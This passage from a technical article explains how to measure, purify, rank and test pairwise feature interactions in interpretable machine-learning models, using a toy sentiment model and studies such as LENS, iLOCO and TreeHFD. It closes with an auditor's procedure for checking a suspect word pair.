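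The bound fails for strongly correlated features, though. Suppose two words occur together in 49% of texts, neither occurs in 49%, and each occurs alone in 1%. Each step leaves 96% of the imbalance, so reducing it to 1% takes 113 steps. The algorithm still converges, but a program that stops after a few rounds could leave much of the main effect in the pair. The *purify* function in InterpretML, the software library that provides EBMs, stops when it reaches the user's tolerance or when purity no longer improves. By default, it processes rows and columns in random order to avoid favouring one feature.

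For two words, a formula makes the repetition unnecessary. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, derive the form that pure terms take when features are categories. In the case of two 0/1 features, the pair term is +c/p when both or neither are present and −c/p when only one is, where p is the share of texts with that combination. Its second difference has to equal the pair weight, which gives

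c = w_ij / (1/p_both + 1/p_i only + 1/p_j only + 1/p_neither)

For the toy model, c is −2.4/19.84 = −0.121, and dividing by 0.12 gives −1.008 again.

### Which texts to average over

The decomposition is unique only for a given set of weights. Lengerich and colleagues try three kinds. Uniform weights treat all combinations of feature values as equally common, empirical weights use each combination's frequency in the training data, and Laplace weights add the two so no combination has a weight of zero. They regard the true distribution of the data as the correct choice, but it is seldom known. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) uses the empirical distribution for its identifiability condition. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2024) describes the algorithm with simple averages, then replaces them with weighted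 averages for data that are not uniform and independent.

In the toy model, the choice makes a large difference. Apart from the first two rows, the table assumes that "not" occurs in 40% of texts and "good" in 30%. A word's effect is the difference between its main effect when it is present and when it is absent:

| Coding or weighting | Effect of "good" | Effect of "not" | Pair, both present | Pair, only "good" |
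|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 coding | +1.60 | −0.30 | −2.40 | 0 |
| Uniform weights | +0.40 | −1.50 | −0.60 | +0.60 |
| Both words in 4% of texts | +1.13 | −0.70 | −1.74 | +0.27 |
| Both in 12% (independent) | +0.64 | −1.02 | −1.01 | +0.67 |
| Both in 20% | +0.29 | −1.06 | −0.55 | +1.09 |

In the last three rows, each word's frequency stays the same and only the correlation between the words changes. If "good" usually comes with "not", a model that uses only "good" can predict much of the penalty, so the main effect of "good" includes that part. The pair term then shrinks for the usual combination and grows for the unusual one.

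Numerical features behave in the same way. Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, gives the exact decomposition of the product x₁x₂ for two normally distributed features with average 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Each feature gets the main effect

ρ/(1 + ρ²) × (x² − 1)

which is zero only if ρ is zero. At a correlation of 0.5, the pure pair term has 36% of the product's variance, and at 0.9 it has about 1%. This is because two nearly equal features have a product close to the square of either one, and a square needs only one feature.

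The problem is smaller when words are rare, as they often are, and occur independently. If "not" and "good" each occurred in 1% of texts, the pure pair term would be −2.35 when both are present, nearly the same as in 0/1 coding. But if half of the texts with either word also contained the other, the pair term would be only −0.80, and the effect of "good" would fall from 1.6 to 0.80. Pairs of related words, which are often the ones that interest an auditor, are therefore the most sensitive to the choice.

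Correlation also makes it harder to learn which version is right. According to *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?* (2026), when inputs are strongly correlated, the data may not determine whether an effect involves two features or more, and which of these a model learns is then arbitrary. The result can change with the random seed used for training. Purification doesn't solve this, because it only rewrites the function the model has learned.

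In the extreme case, when two words always or never occur together, the decomposition is no longer unique. Ferrere and colleagues point out that this problem comes from the data, so any decomposition of this kind has it. They choose the simplest version, adding main effects first and pair terms only if something is left to explain, so two words that never occur together get no pair term.

With this approach, main effects alone reproduced a classifier's output almost perfectly on 8,124 mushrooms described by 22 features. Main effects explained only 0.3% of the variance for a model of poker hands, where combinations of cards decide the outcome. The mushroom result applies only to the feature combinations in the data, out of about 10¹⁴ possible ones, so the classifier might still have interactions that would matter for other mushrooms.

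Laplace weights avoid the gap by adding one imaginary text for each combination of features. Suppose 1,000 texts never contain "not" and "good" together, but a factorised model still gives the pair a weight of −2.4. With Laplace weights, the pair term is −2.38 when both words are present and less than 0.01 in absolute value otherwise. This accurately describes what the model would do with a text containing both words, but none of the 1,000 texts supports it.

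For numerical features, *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026), by Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, works out the exact form of the pure terms if the data have some minimum density everywhere in a rectangular region. Real data can easily violate this condition. For example, a rectangle around California includes a large area of ocean with no houses.

### What purification changed in real models

Lengerich and colleagues purified GA²Ms and boosted decision trees of depth at most two, trained on several public datasets. Unlike the GA²Ms, the boosted trees fit main effects and pair effects together, without favoring main effects.

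In a model of California house prices, the unpurified heatmap for latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this error, which Lengerich and colleagues attribute to the influence of the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas. The unpurified model predicted prices no worse, but its heatmap was misleading.

COMPAS is a dataset of defendants in Florida and the scores a commercial system gave for their risk of reoffending. On this dataset, many main effects that boosted trees learned directly had the opposite sign from those of the other models. Purified main effects agreed much better. Their strength varied considerably with the weights, and the paper is inconsistent about whether their signs ever changed. Even a change in strength can matter to someone auditing such a system for bias, because the weights are chosen after training.

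Fitting the main effects first, as GA²Ms do, helps separate them from the pair effects, but not always. In models that predict deaths in intensive care, purification left the GA²M's curve for age almost unchanged but considerably changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that appears in many pairs. That curve also depended on the weights, particularly near a value of 50. Some purified curves were more jagged than the originals, so the pair terms had been hiding noise in the main effects.

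Purification can also change the conclusions of experiments that compare methods for finding interactions. Lengerich and colleagues reinterpret a 2016 study by Wright, Ziegler and König, who tested random forests on simulated genetic effects. One simulation had only a pair term with coefficient 1, and another also had two main effects of 1. After purification with uniform weights, each main effect is 0.5 in the first simulation and 1.5 in the second, but the pure interactions are the same size. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that the forests more readily found the interactions of features with strong main effects, whereas the study had seemed to show that random forests are bad at learning interactions.

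Bénard's algorithm, TreeHFD, is designed for tree ensembles and a limited sample of data. It fits the constant, main effects and pair terms of each tree by least squares, with a penalty for rows and columns whose averages are not zero. He compared it with TreeSHAP, a common tool for computing SHAP interaction values for trees. In a simulation with features correlated at 0.5, TreeHFD recovered a pure pair term with a mean squared error of 0.04, against 0.35 for TreeSHAP. The term's variance is only 0.45, so TreeSHAP's error was nearly as large as the effect. TreeSHAP was not designed to compute pure terms, so the comparison favours TreeHFD, but people do read TreeSHAP's interaction values as if they were free of main effects.

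On real data, Bénard measured how strongly each pair term correlated with the main effects of its own features, which would be zero for a pure term. With TreeHFD, the largest correlation was 0.07 or less on every dataset where he could compute it. With TreeSHAP, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.90. When he applied both methods to the same tree-based model of California house prices, the pair of latitude and longitude accounted for 16% of the variance according to TreeSHAP and 4% according to TreeHFD.

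### What an auditor should record

Purification is not yet routine. Krúpová and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that the effects in their car insurance models are not unique and that adding pairs can change a variable's contribution, but they leave purification outside the scope of their work.

An auditor who reports a pair's contribution should therefore record how the features were coded, the baseline, and which weights were used. The coding affects even the pair weight. If the toy model wrote absence as −1 instead of 0, the weight for (not, good) would be −0.6 instead of −2.4, because each feature would then range from −1 to +1. The second difference of the four scores is −2.4 in every version, so it is useful to report it as well.

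The record should state the baseline explicitly, as in "compared with a text that contains neither word" or "compared with the average text". "The contribution of the pair" is unclear because it doesn't name a baseline. The record should also name the collection of texts used for the weights and any smoothing, and give the number of texts with both words, with each word alone, and with neither. With these four counts and the four corresponding scores, anyone can recompute the pure pair term of two words under other weights.

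The counts also show when a description is out of date. If the toy model were applied to a collection in which 70% of texts contain "not", with the words still independent, the average effect of "good" would be 1.6 − 2.4 × 0.7 = −0.08. The model would still score any given text the same way, but a report listing "good" as a positive word would be wrong about its average effect.

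## Ranking pairs across a dataset and testing whether they hold up

Sorting pairs by the size of their weights puts the strongest possible effects at the top, but these may hardly ever occur. For two independent words that appear in shares p_i and p_j of the texts, the pair term in centred coding has a variance of

w_ij² × p_i(1 − p_i) × p_j(1 − p_j)

In the toy sentiment model, "not" appears in 40% of texts and "good" in 30%, so the pair's variance is 5.76 × 0.24 × 0.21 = 0.290, out of a total variance of 0.626. A pair with a weight of −5 whose words each appear in 1% of texts has a variance of 0.002. Its weight is about twice as large in magnitude, but it explains less than a hundredth as much of the variation in scores.

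For correlated words, the variance of the pure pair term is

w_ij² / (1/p_both + 1/p_i only + 1/p_j only + 1/p_neither)

which equals the first formula if the words are independent. If half of the texts with each of the two rare words also contained the other, the pair's variance would be 0.042, about 17 times as much. Related words therefore matter more than their separate frequencies suggest.

Pairs that have a large effect on only a few texts rank low by variance, just as they do when pairs are chosen by how much error they remove. The rare pair occurs in one text in 10,000, but there it divides the odds of a positive review by 148. Also sorting by weight would reveal such pairs, although the largest weights often come from the fewest examples. Another option is to count how many predictions change class when a pair's term is removed. Removing the (not, good) term changes the class of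 12% of texts, whose scores go from −1.1 to +1.3, while removing the rare pair's term changes at most 0.01%.

### Counting how often a feature is present

Moeyersoms, d'Alessandro and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Classification Models Built on High-Dimensional Sparse Data*, showed how misleading coefficients can be when most features are absent from most examples. They studied a linear model that uses several million 0/1 features to predict interest in a luxury retailer from the websites a person has visited.

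The two alternative rankings start from individual users. The first is based on a smallest set of visited sites whose removal would change the user's predicted class, and it credits the sites in that set. The second uses approximate Shapley values, which credit a site when it pushes the sum of the weights over the classification threshold. Both rankings add up the credit over all users, which accounts for how often each site occurs. They were nearly identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97 among the top 1,000 sites.

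To compare rankings, the team set every feature outside the top k to zero and counted how many users the model still correctly classified as interested. For almost any k, keeping the sites with the largest coefficients left only about half as many users correctly classified as keeping the top sites from the new rankings. By coefficient, ebay.com ranked 17th, with 0.17% of the total weight, but it ranked first in the counterfactual ranking, with 7% of the total credit. Ranking by frequency alone is no better a guide to what the model uses. It put answers.com first, a site that was not in the top ten of either new ranking.

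These results come from one company's data and a model without pairs. The problem should be worse for pairs, because a pair is present only when both of its features are.

### A layer that learns which words to connect

*Improving Interpretability via Explicit Word Interaction Graph Layer* (Sekhon, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adds a layer called WIGRAPH to neural text classifiers, which otherwise have no list of pair weights to sort. For every pair of words, the layer learns one probability that the two are connected. It sits directly after the layer that turns words into vectors, and it adds to each word's vector a transformed average of the vectors of the words connected to it in the same text. During training, WIGRAPH draws connections at random according to their probabilities, and a penalty on connections keeps the graph sparse.

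One review calls a work "not nearly good as" its influences. In this review, a variant of the layer that also selects single words selected "good" but not "not". It still connected the two words, so the classifier could use their combination.

The connection probabilities had a weak negative correlation with how often words occur together, between −0.09 and −0.12 on four datasets, so the ranking isn't just a list of common word pairs. Koromilas and colleagues similarly found a near-zero correlation for pair terms in GPT-2 Small. The negative sign may come partly from training. The penalty acts on a connection only when both words appear in a text, so it has more chances to lower the probabilities of frequent pairs.

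However, a connection probability doesn't measure a pair's contribution to the score. It has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the pair raises or lowers the score. It also covers only one of the places where the classifier can combine words. Later layers combine them too, so a pair with a low probability could still interact strongly there. Sekhon and colleagues compared accuracy using only the top connections with accuracy using none, for four classifiers on six datasets. The top connections improved accuracy in 21 of the 24 cases, but never by more than 1.8 percentage points.

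### Friedman's H² and its denominator

For a model of any kind, one can measure interactions from the predictions alone. Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu proposed a widely used measure, H², in 2008. To compute it for one pair:

1. Choose a grid of values for each of the two features.
2. For each combination of values, set the two features to it in many real examples, leave their other features unchanged, and average the model's predictions. This gives a table of average predictions.
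3. Split the table into an average, a main effect of each feature, and a remainder, the interaction.
4. Compute the variance M of the main effects and the variance Δ of the remainder.

Then H² = Δ/(M + Δ), the share of the pair's joint effect that isn't additive.

This is a reasonable description of a single pair, but ranking pairs by it can give strange results. In the toy model, (not, good) has M = 0.336 and Δ = 0.290, so H² is 0.46. Suppose the rare words with the pair weight of −5 have no effect on their own in 0/1 coding. Their M is then 0.00005 and their Δ is 0.00245, so H² is 0.98. H² ranks the rare pair far above (not, good), although the rare pair's interaction variance is less than a hundredth as large.

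Gao and Sun (2026) prove in *Beyond Interaction Scores* that when pair u has a larger Δ than pair v, H² still ranks v higher if and only if M_u/Δ_u > M_v/Δ_v. Strong main effects can therefore make H² rank a stronger interaction below a weaker one.

More data may not solve the problem. In an example from Gao and Sun, the true function is 10x₁ + x₁x₂, each feature is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the fitted model adds a small error εx₃x₄. The true pair has an H² of 1/101, while the false pair has an H² of 1 however small ε becomes, because x₃ and x₄ have no main effects. Ranking by Δ alone puts the true pair first whenever ε is below 1.

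Gao and Sun tested both rankings on twelve functions with known interactions, using XGBoost, a program that builds a model from many small decision trees. Recall@15, the share of true pairs ranked in the top 15, was 0.48 for H² and 0.88 for Δ. Both rankings used the same fitted models, so the whole difference came from the division by M + Δ in H². Of the false pairs in the top 15 of H², 88% combined two features that had no effect on the outcome. SHAP interaction values for trees did about as well as Δ, with a Recall@15 of 0.87. Gao and Sun credit earlier work by Inglis, Parnell and Hurley with leaving out the denominator.

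### Testing thousands of pairs at once

Even a good ranking doesn't show where to cut off the list, because noise alone gives nearly every pair a small interaction. Testing each pair separately still selects too many pairs by chance. If none of the 1,225 pairs among 50 features had an effect, tests at the 5% level would select about 61 of them, and with a vocabulary of 10,000 words they would select about 2.5 million.

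The usual remedy is to limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false pairs among those selected. Gao and Sun use a procedure by Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli. It sorts the p-values of all P pairs and looks for the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most

0.05 × k / (P × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/P))

It then keeps the k pairs with the smallest p-values, or none if no k qualifies. The sum in the denominator makes the procedure stricter but valid however the p-values depend on each other. This matters because the pairs share features and their p-values come from the same models.

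With 1,225 pairs, the sum is about 7.7, so the procedure keeps a single pair only if its p-value is below 5.3 in a million. With 10,000 words, that limit falls to about 5 in 100 billion.

Thresholds this low rule out some simple tests. One such test repeatedly simulates outcomes from a model without interactions, refits the flexible model to them, and counts how often a pair's strength exceeds its strength in the real data. With B refits, the p-value can't be smaller than 1/(B + 1), so keeping three of 1,225 pairs requires about 63,000 refits. Gao and Sun estimate that this would take five days on one graphics processor. With 100 refits, the test kept no pairs in any of their 440 runs.

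### Refitting without the features

Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, measure an interaction by how much prediction error increases when features are left out. Let Δ_j be the increase in error when the model is retrained without feature j, and Δ_jk the increase without either j or k. The score is

iLOCO_jk = Δ_j + Δ_k − Δ_jk

Leaving out either "good" or "not" removes that word's main effect and the pair term. Leaving out both words removes the two main effects and the pair term once each. The sum Δ_j + Δ_k therefore counts the pair term twice, while Δ_jk counts it once, so subtracting Δ_jk from the sum gives the pair's contribution. With squared error and independent words, this difference in the toy model is 0.376 + 0.540 − 0.626 = 0.290, which is exactly the variance of the pair term.

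To compute a confidence interval for the score of a pair of features j and k, Little and colleagues train four models on half of the data: one with all features, one without j, one without k and one without both. They then use the four models' errors to compute the score for each example in the other half. The interval is the average of these values plus or minus a margin based on their spread. If it excludes zero, the pair counts as significant.

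Models can be shared between pairs, but testing every pair among M features still requires 1 + M + M(M − 1)/2 models, which is 1,276 for 50 features and about 50 million for 10,000 words. To reduce the computation, Little and colleagues also train many small models, typically 10,000, each on a random 20% of the examples and 20% of the features. About 64% of these models leave out both features in any given pair, and averaging their predictions replaces a refit. With 500 features and 10,000 examples, this took about three minutes, compared with an hour and a half for separate refits. But the result describes the collection of small models, so it can't be used to audit an existing model.

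The intervals don't correct for the number of pairs. Little and colleagues searched 15,972 cocktail recipes for combinations of ingredients that affect a cocktail's rating. They considered 200 ingredients, which form 19,900 pairs, and used 90% intervals. They found notable interactions between triple sec and agave syrup, and between coffee liqueur and espresso. But if every true score were zero, about 1,990 of the intervals would exclude zero by chance.

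Dependence between features can also affect the score. If two features are important but nearly interchangeable, leaving out either one makes little difference, but leaving out both does a lot of damage, so the score is strongly negative. Little and colleagues present this as a second use for their method, because it finds important features that other measures miss. But the same effect can cancel out a real interaction between two such features.

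Dependence can make the score positive as well. In data on how acceptable cars are to buyers, one of the most important pairs was "4 doors" and "5 or more doors". No car belongs to both categories, so the data contain no evidence of a pair weight, but the score can be positive without one. Suppose two-door cars have no column of their own, and cars with four doors and cars with five or more are equally acceptable, and more acceptable than two-door cars. Leaving out either column mixes one of the better groups with the two-door cars. Leaving out both mixes all three groups, but adds less error than the two separate omissions combined.

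### Two models trained on separate data

Gao and Sun's own method, LENS, needs only two models, however many pairs there are. It rests on the idea that noise in one sample is unlikely to produce the same pattern in another:

1. Divide the data into three equal parts. Train one model on the first part and another on the second, using the same algorithm.
2. For each pair, compute the first model's table of average predictions, as for H², and remove the main effects. The strength a of the pair is the square root of Δ. Rank the pairs by strength.
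3. Compute the same table for the second model, using examples from the third part of the data.
4. Measure how much of the first table's pattern is present in the second, as θ = ⟨r₁, r₂⟩/⟨r₁, r₁⟩. Here r₁ and r₂ are the two tables without main effects, and the brackets stand for the weighted average of the products of matching cells. If the tables are identical, θ is 1, and if they are unrelated, it is close to 0.
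5. Test whether the reproduced strength, θ × a, exceeds a minimum. The examples in the third part provide the standard error.
6. Apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure once to the p-values of all pairs.

The minimum in step 5 is the largest of three numbers: a quarter of the pair's own strength, a quarter of the typical strength of all pairs, and 2% of the standard deviation of the first model's predictions.

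For two words, every table without main effects is a multiple of the same four-cell pattern, so if both models are pairwise, θ is the second model's pair weight divided by the first's. If the weight for (not, good) is −2.4 in the first model and −2.0 in the second, θ is 83%. The pair's strength in the first model is 0.54, so the reproduced strength is 0.45, well above the required 0.13 (a quarter of 0.54).

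#### Why replication needs a minimum strength

A pattern can replicate across models without being in the data. Gao and Sun give the example of a decision tree with three leaves, fitted to an outcome ax₁ + bx₂ whose features are −1 or +1. If the tree splits on x₂ only when x₁ is +1, it contains an interaction of (b/2)x₁x₂ that the true function doesn't have. Another tree of the same shape, trained on new data, will contain it too. Comparing two models cancels their independent errors, but errors that the algorithm makes every time will remain.

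These shared errors are often tiny, so θ alone doesn't reveal them. On artificial data with 1,225 pairs and no interactions, neural networks reproduced so many faint patterns that LENS kept an average of 403 pairs without its 2% rule, compared with none when the rule was applied.

The minimum strength also doesn't replace comparing the two models' patterns. In another simulation, with three true pairs among 1,225, LENS with XGBoost kept almost exactly the right three. Keeping every pair whose strength in the first model exceeded the minimum left about six, half of them false. Requiring the same strength in both models, without comparing their patterns, hardly helped. A model that fits noise has some interaction in many pairs, so a pair can be strong in both models even when its patterns in them differ.

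The 2% rule is hard to meet for rare words. The toy model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.79, so the reproduced strength must exceed 0.016. Two words that each occur in 1% of texts need a reproduced weight of at least 1.6, but two that each occur in 0.1% need about 16. LENS also weights the cells of each table as if the features were independent, so it understates the importance of rare words that usually occur together.

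#### How well the methods found known pairs

Gao and Sun compared LENS with five other methods on artificial data. One was DIAMOND, which creates a fake copy of every feature, imitating the correlations among the real ones but unrelated to the outcome. It keeps the pairs that score clearly higher than pairs involving copies. Another was FAST, with held-out data deciding how many of its top pairs to keep. The table gives averages over 20 runs of 20,000 examples each. "False" is the share of a method's selected pairs that are false:

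| Method | No true pairs: runs that selected any | Three true pairs: found | False | Ten benchmark functions: found | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS | 10% | 100% | 1% | 62% | 0% |
| DIAMOND | 90% | 93% | 18% | 31% | 7% |
| iLOCO, separate refits | 45% | 100% | 98% | 60% | 67% |
| iLOCO, small models | 100% | 100% | 99% | 30% | 99% |
| H² with 100 refits | 100% | 100% | 96% | 96% | 72% |
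| FAST | 30% | 100% | 85% | 90% | 51% |

(H² is in the table with a normal approximation for its p-values, since it selects nothing without one.)

LENS missed 38% of the true pairs in the benchmark functions. Many of these pairs are very weak, partly because the benchmark counts a product of several features as an interaction between every two of them. Among the 64 of 104 pairs that move predictions by at least 2% of their spread, LENS found 91% and DIAMOND 45%. This cutoff favours LENS, which has the same one built in. With a 1% cutoff, LENS still found about twice as many pairs as DIAMOND (about 80% versus 38%).

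The separate refits of iLOCO selected 399 pairs when only three were real. Even for two irrelevant features, the four models differ slightly by chance, and with thousands of test examples the interval is narrow enough to exclude zero. The interval is correct for those four models, but a difference between them isn't necessarily an interaction in the data. Gao and Sun ran all these comparisons themselves, so independent tests could be less favourable to LENS.

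#### What replicated in car insurance

Gao and Sun also applied LENS to 678,013 French car insurance policies, with nine features and 36 pairs. In the first of five random splits, the strongest pair was the car's age and brand, and the second model reproduced 78% of its pattern. The car's age and the driver's region ranked fifth, but the second model reproduced only 3% of that pair's pattern. LENS kept the pair of car age and brand in all five splits and never kept car age and region.

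The tables show why. Most of the interaction between age and brand came from new cars of one brand, B12. The first model predicted 2.3 times as many claims for them as the main effects implied, and the second model's correction was nearly the same. This matches the raw data, where new B12 cars had 0.45 claims per policy-year, compared with 0.10 to 0.19 for other brands' new cars and 0.08 for older B12 cars. For age and region, both models gave new cars in each region their own correction, of about the same size. But the corrections mostly disagreed, because each model learned from only a few hundred to a few thousand new cars per region.

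The pairs that LENS kept were also useful for prediction. Adding them to an additive model, 12 on average, gave 90% of the improvement from adding all 36. When Gao and Sun instead added the same number of the strongest pairs, predictions were worse in every split, at each of three sample sizes. With only 20,000 policies per model, LENS kept 6.6 pairs on average, and adding these gave better predictions than adding all 36, because many of the others were mostly noise.

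On two credit datasets, LENS kept an average of only 2.0 and 5.2 pairs. Of the pairs it kept in either of two splits of the same data, only 5% and 21% were kept in both. Gao and Sun regard this as an accurate result when no interaction is strong, but a pair found in one split may not appear in the next.

#### What the p-values don't cover

The standard errors in LENS measure only how much θ varies between examples in the third part of the data, with both models fixed. In the first insurance split, the reproduced share of 78% had a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. Over the five splits, the share for the same pair ranged from 78% to 106%, and the share for the car's age and the driver's claims record ranged from 23% to 119%. Training two new models could therefore change the share by much more than its standard error.

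If the models are pairwise, the second difference of two features is the same in every text, so every example gives the same value of θ and the standard error is zero. LENS then assigns a p-value of 0 or 1, depending on whether the reproduced strength exceeds the minimum, and the correction for multiple testing has no effect. The comparison of the two weights is still informative, but it has no measured error rate. Repeating the split several times and reporting the range of each pair weight would give a better idea of the uncertainty.

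Splitting also leaves each model with fewer examples of rare pairs. If 20 of 20,000 texts contain both words, each model is fit on only about seven of them. A pair may then fail to replicate only because neither model had enough examples.

### When the wrong pair replicates

An interaction can replicate even when it is assigned to the wrong features. Suppose most reviews with "not" also contain "really". A model might then assign part of the −2.4 for (not, good) to (really, good). A second model trained on other reviews from the same source would probably do the same, because the two words are correlated there too.

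Gao and Sun tested this with one true pair and a noisy copy of each of its features, correlated at 0.9 with the original. In 19 of 20 runs with XGBoost, LENS selected the true pair and two false pairs that contained copies. The false pairs were about a seventh as strong as the true pair. Raising the minimum strength from 2% to 10% of the spread of the predictions removed most of the false pairs, but also 84% of the stronger true pairs in the benchmark functions.

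In a sense, LENS was right, because the trees did use those false pairs. It tests for interactions that an algorithm reliably learns, which can differ from those in the process that generated the data. With neural networks, LENS selected the true pair alone in 56 of 60 runs. Gao and Sun therefore suggest that training the second model with a different algorithm might remove such false pairs, along with any true pairs that only one of the algorithms can learn, but they haven't tried it. Finding reviews in which "really" occurs without "not" would also help with those two words.

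### Interaction scores across equally accurate models

If trees and neural networks predict about equally well but use different pairs, we can't use accuracy to choose between them. *Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore examines the range of an interaction's score over many good models. A *Rashomon set* contains every model of a certain type whose error is at most ε larger than that of a reference model.

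As an example, Li and colleagues take the two formulas for a root of ax² + bx + c = 0. Both give a correct root, but they have opposite signs in front of the square root, so a, b and c interact differently in them.

To score a pair within one model, they replace the values of its features with random ones and measure the increase in error, without retraining:

score = φ_ij − φ_i − φ_j

φ_ij is the increase when both features are replaced, and φ_i and φ_j are the increases when each is replaced alone. The signs are the reverse of those in iLOCO. With squared error, the pair (not, good) scores −0.58 in the toy model, which is minus twice the variance of the pair term. The result for the whole set is the interval from the lowest score to the highest.

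It is impossible to search every model in a Rashomon set, so Li and colleagues create some by multiplying the inputs of the reference model by factors close to 1. They raise or lower one feature's factor in small steps until the model exceeds the set's error limit, then combine the factors for several features. In experiments on predicting reoffending and classifying images, the importance of interactions varied greatly among models of similar accuracy.

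This method explores only a small part of the set. If the factors for "not" and "good" are m and n, the toy model's weights become −0.3m, 1.6n and −2.4mn. The pair weight can't change independently of the main effects, and no choice of factors moves the interaction to another pair, such as (really, good). Li and colleagues argue that some choice of factors can match the error of any model in the set, but models with the same error can have different interactions. The true range can be much wider than the one they find.

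For a pairwise model with independent words and squared error, the range of a pair weight is easy to calculate. If the weight changes by d and the main effects are refitted, the error rises by d² × p_i(1 − p_i) × p_j(1 − p_j). Suppose the toy model is the best possible one, and the allowed increase in error is 1% of the variance of its scores. The weight of (not, good) can then be anywhere from −2.75 to −2.05, so the pair lowers the score in every model in the set. The weight of −5 for the two rare words could be anything from −13 to +3, so that pair can raise the score in one model and lower it in another that is almost equally accurate.

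## Judging what a pair means and correcting a wrong one

A pair can be wrong even if it has a large weight, occurs often and replicates in a second model, so a person has to judge whether it makes sense. Two user studies suggest that this is hard when the pair appears as a heatmap.

### Can people read a pair term?

For *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 people without technical training in AI on twelve ways of explaining a prediction. They looked at sample explanations on cards for tasks such as pricing a house or estimating their risk of diabetes. All the participants understood a bar chart of feature importance, but only a few could correctly interpret a heatmap of two features. Jin and colleagues don't report how many, and the cards held made-up content, so the study shows that people had difficulty but doesn't measure how much. Participants wanted to choose which pairs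 to look at, or to have the software put the significant ones first.

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) includes a small experiment that did measure accuracy. Its 25 participants answered multiple-choice questions about how the time of day affects a model's bike rental predictions. They first used *conditional curves*, which show the effect of the hour separately for working days and days off, and then a GA²M's main effect and heatmaps. They got 54% of the answers right with the curves and 34% with the heatmaps. On the harder question, how long the prediction takes to fall by 50 rentals, the figures were 40% and 12%.

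Expertise didn't help with the heatmaps. The 13 participants who called themselves advanced or expert in machine learning got 65% right with the curves and 31% with the heatmaps. But the overall comparison comes from only two questions per display, with 27 of 50 answers correct for the curves and 17 of 50 for the heatmaps. The paper also warns that the study did not counterbalance the order or the datasets. Everybody saw the curves first and practised only with curves, on a simpler model. Both questions were also about what happens when one feature changes, which conditional curves are designed to show.

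A four-cell table is enough for a pair of words, but neither experiment tested one. Such a table is surely easier to read than a heatmap, though the reader still has to add the main effects to it.

### Two replacements for the heatmap

A model with conditional curves has no pair terms. Instead, a feature can have several main effects and a rule for choosing between them. The toy sentiment model needs only one such rule:

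- "not" adds −0.3.
- "good" adds +1.6 if "not" is absent and −0.8 if "not" is present.

These entries give the same four scores as before. They assign the whole −2.4 to "good", but that choice is arbitrary. Keeping "good" at +1.6 and giving "not" two values, −0.3 and −2.7, would produce the same scores.

The entry for "not" has also become misleading. Adding "not" to a review that contains "good" lowers the score by 2.7, because it also switches "good" to its other value. Plots of the 2026 paper's models, called CALMs, mark such switches with a dotted line and an arrow. In the bike model, for example, changing the hour from 6 to 7 a.m. raises the prediction by 36 to 334 rentals more than the hour's curve shows, because other features switch curves at that point.

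This form is exact for two words, but for numerical features it replaces a smooth surface with a few curves, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Across 24 datasets, CALMs were less accurate than EBMs that include pairs on 11, about as accurate on 12 and more accurate on one. CALMs added about eight curves to a model of main effects, while the EBMs added 14 or 15 surfaces. CALMs aren't strictly pairwise, since a rule can depend on two other features at once.

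*BAM* keeps the pair terms, but each of its ellipses is a single hill or valley with a height, a centre, an angle and four widths. The table compares both approaches with EBMs on two datasets that both papers used. It gives the root mean squared error (lower is better), and the BAM models have 15 terms:

| Dataset and method | EBM, main effects only | Simplified form | EBM with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
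| Bike rentals, conditional curves | 100.2 | 62.4 | 54.8 |
| Bike rentals, BAM | 99.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| California house prices, conditional curves | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| California house prices, BAM | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.46 |

On bike rentals, where interactions are strong, both simplified forms keep most of the benefit of pairs. On house prices, BAM does worse than main effects alone. BAM's average result was better than the main-effects EBM's on two of its six datasets, and better than that of the EBM with pairs on one.

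One BAM model predicts survival on the Titanic with three terms. The first raises the score for women in first class, the second lowers it for older passengers in third class, and the third raises it for women travelling without siblings or a spouse. These terms match what historians know about the disaster. But BAM has no separate main effects, so its terms mix main effects with interactions. The term for women in first class would appear even if sex and class had only separate, additive effects. *BAM* includes no user study, so whether people read ellipses more accurately than heatmaps is still unknown.

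### Inspecting a suspect pair

Suppose an auditor doubts the weight of −2.4 for (not, good) and has 1,000 labelled reviews. The first step is to sort them by which of the two words they contain and count the positive ones:

| Words present | Reviews | Positive | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 420 | 210 | 0 |
| only "not" | 280 | 119 | −0.30 |
| only "good" | 180 | 150 | +1.61 |
| both | 120 | 30 | −1.10 |

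The second difference of the log-odds is −2.41. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of 1/count over the positive and negative reviews in all four groups, which is 0.33, so the 95% interval runs from about −3.05 to −1.76. This check doesn't use the model, so it shows whether the pattern is in the data or only in the model. For a rare pair, the interval is often too wide to support a conclusion.

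Next, the auditor reads some reviews from each group. The reviews with both words show what the pair usually stands for. If most of them contain "not good" or "not very good", the pair is probably about negation. If they contain phrases like "good, but not for children", it isn't. The auditor needs the other three groups for comparison, because a phrase that is just as common in reviews with only one of the words doesn't explain the low scores of reviews with both.

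The third step is to look for another feature that often occurs with the pair. The auditor can compare how often every other word occurs in the four groups and investigate those that are much more common when both words are present. Suppose "really" occurs in 90 of the 120 reviews with both words and in none of the other three groups. Fifteen of those 90 reviews are positive, as are 15 of the remaining 30. Without the reviews that contain "really", the second difference is only −1.31, with an interval from −2.2 to −0.4. So the pair still lowers the score, but "really" accounts for much of its weight.

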